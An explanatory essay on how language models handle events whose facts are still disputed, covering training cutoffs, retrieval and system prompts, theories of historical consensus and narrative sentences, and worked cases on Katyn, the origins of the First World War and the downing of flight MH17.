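# How language models should treat events that historians have not yet settled

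## What a language model can know about a recent event

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people use such models through a chat window. These chatbots answer questions about wars, disasters and political crises even when nobody has a full account yet, because police and courts are still collecting evidence, governments are putting out rival versions, and historians have barely started. The right answer at that stage depends partly on what information the model can have, which changes a good deal as the event ages.

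An event is live while people are still investigating or disputing important claims about it. These claims are rarely settled at the same time. The date of an explosion may be certain within an hour, while the death toll may take a year to establish and who ordered it may remain disputed for decades. A claim is settled once competent, independent investigators no longer seriously dispute it. A claim is provisional if the evidence so far supports it but it is likely enough to change that readers should be told.

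News is still a minor use of chatbots, though a growing one. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, a chapter of the yearly *Digital News Report* from the Reuters Institute (2026) at the University of Oxford, found that 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source. The figures come from a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. In the youngest group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. The trade publication Press Gazette pointed out that use did not rise in Britain or the United States.

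People who use chatbots for news most often ask follow-up questions about a story (42%). About 35% ask for the latest news, and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original, so perhaps half of these users do so regularly. The click-through figure is self-reported and may be too high.

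### Three sources of an answer

Most of what a model can say without looking anything up comes from pretraining, the long first stage of its training. The developer runs the model over web pages, books and other documents, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, so that the token that came next would have received a slightly higher probability. After many adjustments the weights contain a lot of information about the world, because knowing who won an election helps to predict the next word of a sentence about it. But the weights don't let the model reread the article a figure came from, and a figure that appeared in ten thousand articles has usually affected the weights more than one from a single inquiry.

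Retrieval supplies information that pretraining missed. When a question comes in, the chatbot runs a search and gives the model the pages it finds as extra text, and the model writes its answer from them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of search. Over two weeks in February 2026, the study put 2,100 multiple-choice questions, drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six languages, to six commercial chatbots. On the American and Canadian questions, the chatbots got 89–97% right with search and 51–61% without it. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so the models' background knowledge helped even with news that was not in their training data.

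Of the chatbots' 1,497 wrong answers, 71.5% came from searches that found nothing useful or found a page on the same topic with different details. For example, when asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, a chatbot answered from an English-language page that gave 10–12%, but the BBC Hindi article gave 7%. An answer counted as correct if it matched the day's article, even if the article was wrong, so a score of 95% measures how faithfully a chatbot relays early reporting.

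How a model uses either kind of material depends on what its developer does after pretraining. In post-training, the developer trains the model further to be a useful assistant that answers questions, admits ignorance, and searches when a search would help. Developers also write standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which the software places at the start of every conversation. Anthropic publishes some of these for its chatbot, Claude, on its *System prompts* pages, but only in a version for certain chats with web search turned off.

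A system prompt can tell a model how to treat recent events and can supply facts about them. The November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would, to point out where its information may be out of date, and neither to confirm nor to deny later claims that it cannot check. In June 2026, after Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends, Anthropic suspended two models to comply with US export controls. The company therefore included a short account of the suspension in the prompt and added that Claude knows of it "only from this notice". Earlier prompts had to state who the US president was, because Claude would otherwise deny that Donald Trump held the office. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic dropped that line for Claude Opus 4.7, whose knowledge ran to January 2026.

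Standing instructions can change an answer's tone as well as its facts. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on paired political requests and found that the model acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time with no added instructions and 60.2% of the time with the instructions Anthropic uses on its own website.

Language models struggle to ignore what they learned in pretraining. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) describes a test in which nine models forecast events that had happened before their training ended, under an instruction to ignore everything after an earlier date. Their forecasts were compared with forecasts on questions whose answers they could not know. The instruction closed 48% of the gap with real ignorance overall, 91% for business questions, and only 33% for politics and geopolitics. The paper attributes the weak result on politics to heavy coverage of events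 such as elections, which it says makes them deeply encoded. That seems plausible, and it matters for live events because wars and political crises are what the press covers most.

### Where training stops

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. Developers often give two dates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page defines a "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and lists it separately from the end of the training data. For Fable 5.1, both fall in June 2026. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the reliable date and July 2025 as the end of the data, so the model has some data on the five months in between but cannot be trusted on them. Opus 5 has a similar gap. Its reliable knowledge ends in May 2026, but a summary of its training data (Anthropic,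 2026) says that web pages were collected from March 2024 to July 2026.

A language model knows less about the months just before its training cutoff because people go on writing about a month for years after it ends. A collection that closes in July holds a few weeks of writing about June but years of writing about any month a decade earlier, including the kinds of encyclopedia articles, court judgments and books that nobody has yet written about June. The way training data is collected and cleaned also skews it toward older text. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's effective cutoff for a given resource can differ drastically from the advertised one, partly because new web crawls include old pages and partly because of failures in removing duplicates.

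The method behind that finding uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. To estimate a model's cutoff, researchers take versions of the same Wikipedia pages from different months and see which month's wording the model predicts best. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of this kind with the known cutoffs of 13 models and found them off by 2.71 years on average. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with training data up to December 2023, predicted the wording from May 2019 best.

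Asking a model for its cutoff date does not help much either. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares three dates for a range of models: the cutoff the developer states, the cutoff the model gives when asked, and a cutoff estimated from testing. For many models the test yields two dates, which is consistent with knowledge that declines in steps.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Estimate from testing |
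|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023 / March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 / December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 / May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | none given | September 2023 | July 2024 |

All four models estimated their own training cutoff too early, by months or by more than a year. One likely reason is that the training data contains relatively little text from the last months before the cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and treats the model's release date as the only strict upper limit.

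A model may leave a recent event out of its answers even when the event is in its training data. Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the change. At least 20 had learned about the reform, but when asked without a date which province an old address is in, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a date to the question produced the new answer in up to 100% of cases. So the models had learned both sets of provinces and used the old one by default. In a smaller follow-up with step-by-step reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers when their standing instructions included today's date.

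Part of the trouble may be that a model has no single estimate of the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2030 there", and compared the probability of a past verb (*was*, *were*) with that of a present or future one (*is*, *are*, *will*). The first year for which the past verbs are less probable is, in effect, the present implied by the model's verb choices. In models that had only been pretrained, that year was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff. The researchers also asked models what year it is, and the answer became stable only in post-training. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the answer to that question in 94.6% of cases, but changed the choice of verbs in only 1.7%.

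### One explosion at four distances

Suppose an explosion destroys the ferry terminal in Port Alder, an invented city. By evening, the interior ministry has announced that 40 people died and blamed separatists. The opposition says 200 died and blames a stray naval shell.

On the day of the explosion, a model has learned nothing about it from pretraining. Pretraining does supply background, such as where the city is and what the separatists have done before. That background is useful but risky, because a model can fill the gaps with what usually happens. Of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified, 8.2% came from chatbots overriding the evidence they had retrieved with their own reasoning or prior beliefs. Specific facts about the explosion have to come from retrieved reports that are a few hours old. With search turned off, a model under instructions like those for Opus 5 should neither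 confirm nor deny the explosion. But it might flatly deny it, as ChatGPT denied in January 2026 that the United States had captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

A month later, probably no chatbot on the market has trained on the explosion yet, because developers need time between the end of the data and the release (Fable 5.1's data stop in June 2026 and it went on sale on 1 September). The web now has thousands of pages about Port Alder. Most repeat one of the two original versions, and a few have hospital lists or satellite images. Which pages reach the model depends on the search, which differs between products for reasons unrelated to quality. In February 2026 the chatbot Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet cited it in none. Suzgun and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to the BBC's restrictions on automated copying.

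Two years later, a commission of inquiry reports that 113 people died and that a fire in a fuel store set off the blast, but it leaves open who allowed fuel to be kept there. Newer models' pretraining data includes the explosion, but mostly as it was described in the first weeks. The commission's report came out either after their cutoff or in the last months before it, which the training data covers thinly. If the Vietnamese result carries over, a model could have learned both figures, 40 and 113, and still answer 40 when simply asked how many people died. Including a date in the question may help less than it did with Vietnam's provinces, because the provinces changed on a particular day, while the death toll at Port Alder was always 113 and only the evidence improved. Retrieval can bring in the report if the chatbot searches, but a model that already has an answer in its weights has less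 reason to search. Some people will also be using older models. Haiku 4.5 was still in Anthropic's line-up in September 2026, nineteen months after its reliable knowledge cutoff.

Nobody has yet studied how language models' knowledge of an event changes over twenty years, but the way today's models handle the events of 2006 gives some idea. After twenty years, most of what a model knew about Port Alder would come from pretraining, with court judgments, memoirs and history books in the data alongside the original press reports. Retrieval would matter mainly for new findings, such as those from a newly opened archive. This assumes that people kept writing about Port Alder. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs the "New Tail" of events after the cutoff with a "Forgotten Past", history that current web text seldom mentions, and reports that models do worse on both. Performance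 suffers most for regions that digitised their records late or unevenly. An obscure disaster in a poor country could go from too recent to too rarely mentioned without ever being well covered in between.

After the first day, the model always has to deal with two bodies of text: early accounts that are plentiful, partisan and incomplete, and scarcer later ones that have survived more checking. Pretraining rewards correct predictions of the ministry's press release and the commission's findings equally, and only the dates and bylines that survive in the text indicate that one supersedes the other. A search can return the two side by side. A developer therefore has to use post-training or standing instructions to ask the model to treat them differently. Anthropic does this in the Opus 5 prompt, which instructs the model to state "settled facts and broad consensus plainly" and give no verdict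 of its own on what people genuinely contest. To follow that instruction about Port Alder, a model would need some way of telling which claims have settled.

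## What makes a claim about the past settled

The best sign that a claim about the past is settled is a consensus among historians. They have a consensus when qualified people working independently agree, and their shared evidence best explains why. If they agree because a ministry pays them all, or because they all copied the same textbook, their agreement gives an outsider little reason to believe the claim.

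Popular belief doesn't settle a claim about the past. Most people with a view about a war have never looked at the evidence, so adding more of them doesn't make the view more likely to be true. An official finding can be an excellent source, but it doesn't settle a claim by itself, because a court or commission of inquiry works under its own rules and sometimes answers to a government with a stake in the result. Age alone doesn't settle a claim either. Time helps when an archive opens or a frightened witness becomes free to talk, but witnesses also die and papers get lost, so some claims become harder to check. The origin of COVID-19 may turn out to be one of them.

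### Five kinds of claim about one massacre

In April 1943, German radio announced that mass graves of Polish officers had been found in the Katyn forest, in the German-occupied west of the Soviet Union, and that the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, had killed them. The Soviet government blamed the Germans for the next 47 years. A Soviet commission under the surgeon Nikolai Burdenko found the Germans guilty in 1944. At Nuremberg, where the Allies tried the leading Nazis, Soviet prosecutors charged them with killing 11,000 Polish officers at Katyn in September 1941. The judges heard three witnesses from each side and left Katyn out of their judgment. In April 1990 the Soviet government admitted that the NKVD had killed the officers, and in 1992 Russia released the Politburo's order for the shootings, dated 5 March 1940.

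People make at least five kinds of claim about an event like this, and at Katyn they settled at very different times.

| Kind of claim | The claim at Katyn | When it settled |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: did it happen? | Someone shot Polish prisoners and buried them in the forest. | By 1944, when both governments said so |
| Scale: how large was it? | The NKVD killed 4,421 people at Katyn and 21,857 in the whole operation. | Broadly in 1992, when Russia released a KGB note from 1959 with these totals |
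| Responsibility: who did it? | The NKVD did it on the Politburo's orders. | For most historians outside the Soviet bloc, long before 1990; beyond serious dispute by 1992 |
| Characterisation: what should people call it? | It was a mass murder, a war crime or a genocide. | Few historians dispute "mass murder"; "genocide" is still in dispute |
| Cause and meaning: why did it happen, and what did it lead to? | Stalin wanted to remove people who might lead a future Poland. | Partly open, including why the NKVD spared about 400 of the prisoners |

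Who was responsible for the Katyn shootings depended on when they happened. The Red Army held the area until July 1941, so if the prisoners died in spring 1940, only the Soviets could have shot them. Whether the shootings were genocide depends on a definition as well as on facts. In law, genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Two historians could agree on who was shot, when and by whom, and still disagree over whether the NKVD was destroying part of a nation or getting rid of political opponents.

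More evidence may never end a disagreement about how to judge an event. In *Our Knowledge of the Past*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker (2004) gives the example of the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s. Historians can agree on what happened and on its causes and effects, yet one can still see a more civilised country with greater economic security while another sees the decline of American individualism. The first will write more about unemployed workers' living standards and the second about the growth of the federal government.

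### When agreement is evidence

Somebody always dissents, so an outsider needs a way to decide whose dissent counts. Professional institutions can be unreliable guides. Tucker points out that German universities under the Nazis rejected relativity and turned history into racist fantasy. *Our Knowledge of the Past* therefore looks at the make-up of the group that agrees. Tucker argues that agreement among historians indicates knowledge if nobody coerced them, if there are enough of them, and if they differ so much in other ways that no common bias could explain the agreement. Tucker calls such a group "uniquely heterogeneous", where "uniquely" means that no equally mixed group agrees on a rival view.

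The Holocaust is the clearest case. In Tucker's *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism*, the historians who agree that it happened are Jewish and Gentile, German and British, left-wing and right-wing, while the deniers are all Nazis or Nazi sympathisers. Shared knowledge explains the historians' agreement better than any bias could, but a shared bias is enough to explain why the deniers agree.

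The number of experts who agree matters because outsiders may not notice the ties within a small group. The blogger Neil Godfrey (2025), in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, quotes Tucker's example of four scientists who agree but who might be a professor, her assistant, her former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote to get tenure. Tucker thinks a few hundred people scattered across countries, institutions and professions are usually enough. If only a handful of experts can judge a question, they may well know the answer, but their agreement proves little, so an outsider has to follow their reasoning.

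Could a mixed group still agree for bad reasons? The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that this happens often in science. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, sets out how Tucker answers. Suppose a group has *n* subgroups, each with its own bias *B*. Let *C* be the event that they all agree and *K* the possibility that they share knowledge. Tucker takes Solomon to be saying that

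P(C | B₁) × P(C | B₂) × … × P(C | Bₙ) > P(C | K).

The probability that bias would lead every subgroup to the common view shrinks quickly as the number of subgroups grows. If there are five, and each has a 50% chance of being led there by its bias, the product is about 3%. So Tucker concludes that knowledge is normally the better explanation.

Miller rejects this because biases often favour the same answer. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, standard physiology implied that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from daily antacids than they would from a single course of antibiotics. The product is also the probability of perfect unanimity, which is rare whatever the cause. If each of 100 people has a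 95% chance of believing something, the chance that all of them do is about 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%.

Miller's own account has three conditions, which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Social calibration.** The people who agree use the same standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their key terms. Two historians who both call a government "responsible" for a famine haven't agreed on much if one means that it planned the famine and the other that it failed to send grain.
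- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Different kinds of evidence all seem to support the claim, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree have different backgrounds and interests. Miller imagines several kinds of study that all find passive smoking harmless, and then a discovery that tobacco companies helped to pay for every one of them.

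This account differs from Tucker's mainly in requiring an outsider to look at the evidence as well as the people. In *Historiographic Reasoning*, Tucker (2025) also stresses independent evidence and describes how historians build detailed knowledge from several independent sources that fit together.

### How the tests do on Katyn

Historians and textbooks across the Soviet bloc agreed for decades that the Germans had shot the Poles at Katyn. Many historians shared this view, but it fails Tucker's requirement that agreement be uncoerced. The Bulgarian pathologist Marko Markov had signed a report in 1943 that implicated the Soviets. After a communist-led government put him on trial, he withdrew his findings and testified for the Soviet prosecution at Nuremberg.

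The report Markov had signed fails the test too. Germany had invited twelve forensic doctors to the graves, and all but one came from countries it had occupied or counted as allies. The group was small and hardly diverse, and some members were not free to refuse, but their conclusion was correct. According to Miller, a claim may still be true and well supported when the consensus on it fails the conditions, but the agreement itself adds no support.

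The evidence was much more reliable than either group. The letters, diaries and newspapers on the bodies stopped in spring 1940, when the prisoners' families also stopped hearing from them. The bullets were German-made, which seemed to count against the German account until it emerged that the manufacturer had exported such ammunition before the war. Burdenko's commission reported finding papers dated as late as June 1941, which would have cleared the NKVD. Those papers are a problem for anyone who relies on consilience alone, because a government that controls the graves can plant evidence in them. Independent investigators with access to the site would have guarded against this, but Burdenko's commission consisted entirely of Soviet citizens.

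By the definition of a settled claim, Soviet denials did not keep the question of responsibility open until 1990, because the people making them weren't independent. Around 1990, historians inside the Soviet Union, among them Natalia Lebedeva, became able to work on NKVD records and publish what they found. Those who still deny Soviet guilt are mostly Russian communists and nationalists, the kind of narrow group that Tucker would expect.

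Neither test is easy to apply from a collection of documents. Someone who read only Soviet publications in 1970 would have found near-perfect agreement and no mention of coercion. People can also disagree about what counts as a diverse group. Godfrey uses Tucker's criteria to defend those who doubt that Jesus existed, arguing that the doubters include atheists, Buddhists and even some Christians. Most specialists would not be persuaded, and they would have to return to the evidence to explain why.

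### What a perfect witness could not know

Some claims about an event cannot be made when it happens, even if nobody lies and no evidence is missing. The philosopher Arthur Danto showed this in the 1960s with an imaginary Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything that happens as it happens, including what people are thinking, and writes it all down immediately. The Chronicler still could not write "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" in 1618. Danto called this a narrative sentence, meaning one that refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one.

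1. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" describes the start of a war and also refers to its end in 1648.
2. The sentence is true only if the war lasts that long.
3. So to know that it is true, a person has to know about the later event.
4. The Chronicler knows everything up to the present and nothing about the future.
5. So the Chronicler cannot know in 1618 that the sentence is true, despite having seen the war begin.

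The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Somebody in 1618 might have guessed that the war would last thirty years, but van den Akker points out in *Knowledge and Narrative* that evidence for a prediction differs from evidence that the event has happened. A determinist might reply that a clever enough Chronicler could calculate the future. Danto held that statements about an open future are not yet true or false. For practical purposes, it is enough that nobody can calculate how long a war will last.

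Haddock observes in *Danto's Dialectic* that the Chronicle keeps growing. By 1648 it contains both the start and the end of the war, and a historian can combine the two entries into the narrative sentence. The limit therefore applies only to the newest entries, whose future is not yet known.

A model asked about last week cannot know that the explosion at Port Alder was the first of a series, that a ceasefire has ended a war, or that a protest was a turning point, because these descriptions depend on what happens later. It should be wary when a news report uses them. But Danto's argument gives it no reason to be vague about whether the explosion happened, how many people it killed or who caused it, since those facts don't depend on the future. If they are uncertain, it is because investigators need more evidence, and sometimes they have enough within a day.

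People may also lack the right concept, which *What did Danto show?*, a recent paper, treats as a separate cause of the same trouble. In 1831 Charles Darwin spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and missed the scored rocks and moraines that a glacier had left around him. Nobody in 1940 could have called the shootings at Katyn genocide, because Raphael Lemkin had not yet coined the word. The paper concludes that Danto's point has little practical importance, since researchers already know that some explanations must wait. That seems fair for researchers, but chatbot users often ask what last week's news will mean, and a fluent answer can easily describe a future that nobody knows.

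Some philosophers, such as Roth (2012) in *The Pasts*, go further and argue that people partly make the past by classifying it, so there is no single fixed past to discover. Danto did not intend this conclusion. People could describe the events of 1618 in new ways from 1648, but that gives no reason to doubt that fighting broke out in 1618.

### If historians always revise

A sceptic could object that no claim about the past is ever settled. *All History Is Revisionist History*, an essay from the US National Endowment for the Humanities, traces historians' quarrels back to Thucydides, who dismissed the work of Herodotus. If historians have been revising one another's work ever since, a model that states anything about the past as settled may only be repeating the view now in fashion.

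The origins of the First World War are a good test, because historians have argued about them for a century. In 1919 the Treaty of Versailles made Germany accept responsibility for the war on behalf of itself and its allies. Governments then published large collections of diplomatic papers, and in the 1920s historians such as Sidney Fay argued that other countries shared the blame. In 1951 a group of French and German historians agreed that the documents did not show that any government had deliberately sought a European war. Ten years later Fritz Fischer used German archives to argue that Germany's leaders had knowingly risked such a war and pursued vast conquests once it began. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) again divided responsibility among several governments, and other historians objected that it understated Germany's share.

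The agreement of 1951 is less impressive than it looks. It joined historians from two countries that had just fought each other twice, but the group was small and both countries wanted reconciliation. Miller warns about experts who agree because agreement is useful, and cites a 1956 report on radiation in which American geneticists hid their disagreements, partly because they feared the public couldn't cope with uncertainty. The historians of 1951 may have done something similar but milder.

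Many claims did not change throughout this debate. Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support on 5 and 6 July, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and German troops entered Belgium on 4 August. Fay, Fischer and Clark all relied on these facts. Some other factual claims turned out to be false when checked. For example, when the German government declared war on France in the first days of the conflict, it claimed that French aircraft had bombed German railways.

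Tucker explains that historians may revise their accounts because they find new evidence, change their minds about what is significant, or judge the same events by different values. Only new evidence is a reason to change a statement of what happened. In *Historiographic Opinion*, a later chapter of the 2004 book, Tucker adds that when a free and varied group of historians keeps disagreeing, the best explanation is that they lack knowledge on that point and are offering opinions.

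Evidence can settle part of a question about causes, so the line between fact and interpretation is not sharp. Fischer changed the debate about the causes of the First World War by finding documents, which shows that the debate is not simply about values. Historians know that Germany backed Austria-Hungary in early July 1914, and they can rule out some answers, such as that Belgium started the war. They have not settled how to divide the blame among the governments that made the main decisions.

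Ordinary revision also differs from revisionism in the bad sense, which means distorting or denying well-established facts. Tucker distinguishes the two by how people respond to new evidence. Fay's successors had to deal with Fischer's documents, and most changed their accounts to some degree, while people who still blame Germany for the Katyn massacre tend to call the Politburo's order for the killings a forgery.

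If a user asks a model who started the First World War, the model could state the events of summer 1914 without hedging, and then explain that historians still disagree about how much Germany was to blame.

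## How a disputed event becomes an established record

By the time historians take up an event, reporters, investigators and judges have usually collected much of the evidence and drawn their own conclusions. Each group applies a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be before it makes a finding. Because these standards differ, an investigator and a judge, for example, can both be right even if they reach different findings from the same evidence.

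| Body | Usual standard of proof | Typical delay | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agencies | Editors' judgement: often two independent sources, or a named official | Minutes to days | Reliance on officials; poor access to war zones |
| Open-source investigators | No common standard; the best publish their working | Days to months | They see only what somebody filmed or recorded |
| UN commissions of inquiry | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | Months to a few years | No power to compel witnesses; governments often refuse them entry |
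| National criminal courts | "Beyond reasonable doubt" or a local equivalent | Two to ten years | They rule only on the charges; defendants may be out of reach |
| International courts | "Beyond reasonable doubt" to convict a person; less consistent in cases between states | Five to fifteen years | They depend on states for evidence and arrests |
| Archives | None, since they hold evidence and make no findings | Twenty years or more | Governments choose what to keep and release |
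| Scholars | No fixed standard; other scholars' criticism | Years to decades | Few people study obscure events |

A news agency protects itself mainly by attributing claims to their sources. "The ministry says 40 people died" is accurate if the ministry said so, whatever the true figure. The problem arises when other outlets repeat the number without attributing it to the ministry.

Open-source investigators work from public material such as videos and satellite images. They might work out where a video was filmed by matching a water tower in it to one on a satellite image, and estimate the time of day from the shadows. Anyone can repeat this work, which makes it easier to trust than an anonymous official's claim. But investigators can learn little this way about an order a general gave in private.

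UN commissions use a fairly low standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe," because their job is to warn governments while there is still time to act. Information meets this standard if it would persuade a careful person that something happened, even though other explanations remain possible. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, uses the same phrase for arrest warrants. Its judges then need "substantial grounds to believe" before they send a case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt before they convict. A chatbot that reports an arrest warrant as a finding of guilt is wrong, because the case has yet to meet those two higher standards.

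The standard of proof is harder to determine in courts that hear cases between states. In *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, Bills (2025) finds that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, words and applies its standard inconsistently. The European Court of Human Rights uses the criminal-court phrase "beyond reasonable doubt", but it also draws inferences when a government withholds evidence. A criminal court is much less free to hold a defendant's silence against them.

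Archives and scholars usually come last. Scholars can use evidence that a court excluded or never saw, and they don't have to reach a verdict by a deadline. But they depend on what the earlier bodies collected, so a poor investigation in the first month can still limit historians fifty years later.

### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014, Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, came down in eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. The first reports put the death toll at 295. The airline corrected this to 298 the next day, and nobody has seriously disputed the number since.

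The cause was disputed. That afternoon a social-media page carrying statements attributed to Igor Girkin, the separatists' military commander, announced that the separatists had shot down a Ukrainian transport plane near the town of Torez. The post soon disappeared. Associated Press reporters had seen a Buk, a tracked anti-aircraft missile launcher, in nearby Snizhne the same day. Ukraine's security service released intercepted phone calls between separatists. On 21 July the Russian defence ministry presented radar data that it said showed a Ukrainian military jet near the airliner, and satellite pictures that it said showed Ukrainian Buks in the area.

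In that first week, the evidence pointed towards the separatists, but much of it came from Ukraine, which was fighting them. A careful answer would have stated the crash and the deaths as fact, called a missile the likely cause, and given the source of each piece of evidence about who was responsible.

In October 2015 the Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents without assigning blame, concluded that a Buk missile had destroyed the plane. Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, had by then accepted that the weapon was a Buk, but placed the launch near Zaroshchenske, a village that Russia said Ukraine's army controlled. The two sides now disagreed mainly about where the missile came from, and most serious discussion no longer involved the jet.

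Police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine worked together as the Joint Investigation Team (JIT). In 2016 they announced that the launcher had come from Russia and had fired from a field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory. In May 2018 they traced it to a Russian army brigade, according to the Dutch government's website, Government.nl. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, had named the same brigade in November 2014 after comparing pictures of the launcher in Ukraine with pictures of a Russian military convoy. The JIT took three and a half years longer, but it could also use phone records and secret witnesses.

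The JIT's membership was an obvious weakness, because it included Ukraine, a suspect in Russia's version of events, but not Russia. The investigators also announced their conclusions at press conferences years before anybody could challenge the evidence in court. According to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the judges criticised these announcements as too categorical but found that they had not made the trial unfair.

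### What the trial added

Dutch prosecutors charged four men with murder: Girkin, his subordinates Sergey Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko, and Oleg Pulatov, who commanded troops around Snizhne. None attended the trial, and only Pulatov sent lawyers, who asked the court to look again at other explanations. According to KHPG, a human rights group in Kharkiv, these requests were one reason the trial took 32 months.

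The judges pieced the launch together from several kinds of evidence:

- A man in Torez photographed a smoke trail from his balcony at 16:25, and somebody in Snizhne photographed one from another angle. The lines of sight cross just west of Pervomaiskyi.
- A separatist fighter, known in court as M58, said that he had seen a missile go up and then a launcher with one missile missing. He described the fighters' joy at hitting a military plane, and their horror when they learned what it was.
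- Satellite pictures of the field from 16 July and from 20 and 21 July differ. The later ones have a scorched patch with wide vehicle tracks leading into it.
- In intercepted calls, separatists discussed moving a Buk to the area. The phones they used connected to masts along the route on which people filmed the launcher.
- Doctors found a piece of metal shaped like part of a bow tie in a crew member's body. Only the newer type of Buk warhead contains pieces of that shape.

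The defence pointed out that the metal weighed only 5.7 grams, while a whole piece weighs 8.1. But in a test explosion, some pieces had broken down to 2.5 grams. Pulatov also claimed that the calls were a trick to make Ukraine believe there was a working Buk when there wasn't, which was hard to reconcile with pictures of the launcher. Other defendants said outside court that somebody had faked the evidence. The judges replied that nobody could have faked so much material, of so many kinds, so quickly and without leaving a trace.

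The judges also tested the main rival account, that a Ukrainian crew near Zaroshchenske had aimed at an Air India plane and hit MH17 by mistake. The Air India plane was already far out of range, and the launcher's radar would have been pointing away from MH17, so the missile could not have picked up its signal. Almaz-Antey's calculations did not help the defence, because the company would not explain its methods in a way other experts could check. The judges also found that evidence from the Russian authorities had repeatedly turned out to be forged or altered.

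In November 2022 the court convicted Girkin, Dubinskiy and Kharchenko and sentenced them to life in prison. The judges found no proof that Girkin knew about the launcher before it fired. They convicted him because, as the separatists' military commander, he could decide whether his forces used such a weapon, and they concluded that he had accepted its use. The court acquitted Pulatov. He had known about the launcher and had met Kharchenko while it was on its way, but the evidence did not show that he had contributed to its use. His acquittal casts no doubt on the findings about the missile and the field it was fired from, which the same judges considered proved.

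The trial therefore settled what hit the plane, where the missile came from and how Dubinskiy and Kharchenko helped get the launcher into position, but not who fired the missile, who gave the order or why. The judges thought the crew had mistaken the airliner for a military plane. In February 2023 the JIT reported strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had decided to supply the launcher, but said the evidence fell short of proof and suspended its work.

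### Four findings and one body of evidence

None of this made Russia responsible as a state, because criminal courts try individuals. Australia and the Netherlands took that question to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. In May 2025 its Council agreed that Russia had broken the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's announcement said the two countries' claims were "well founded in fact and in law". The Council consists of governments, not judges, and the UK Government's *MH17* attributes the decision to "a clear majority" of them.

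Two months later the European Court of Human Rights unanimously reached a similar conclusion. The court's press release, *The Court holds Russia accountable for widespread and flagrant abuses* (2025), explains that either a Russian soldier or a separatist must have fired the missile. The judges did not need to decide which, because Russia was responsible for the actions of both. They held that Russia had violated the victims' right to life by failing to check the target, and had then obstructed the investigation, partly by giving false information. The court's *Q&A* (2025) explains that it made no finding on war crimes because it rules on human rights. The *Q&A* also calls the judgment "an invaluable and comprehensive historical record" of the evidence.

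The JIT, the Dutch judges, the ICAO Council and the European Court are closer to one investigation and three reviews of it than to four independent witnesses. The European Court relied on facts that the JIT and the Dutch court had established. Russia took no part in the later stages of the ICAO and European Court cases, both decided in 2025, so nobody argued its side at those stages. The best reason to believe the account is still the evidence the Dutch court tested, in which photographs, phone records and metal fragments all point to the same field.

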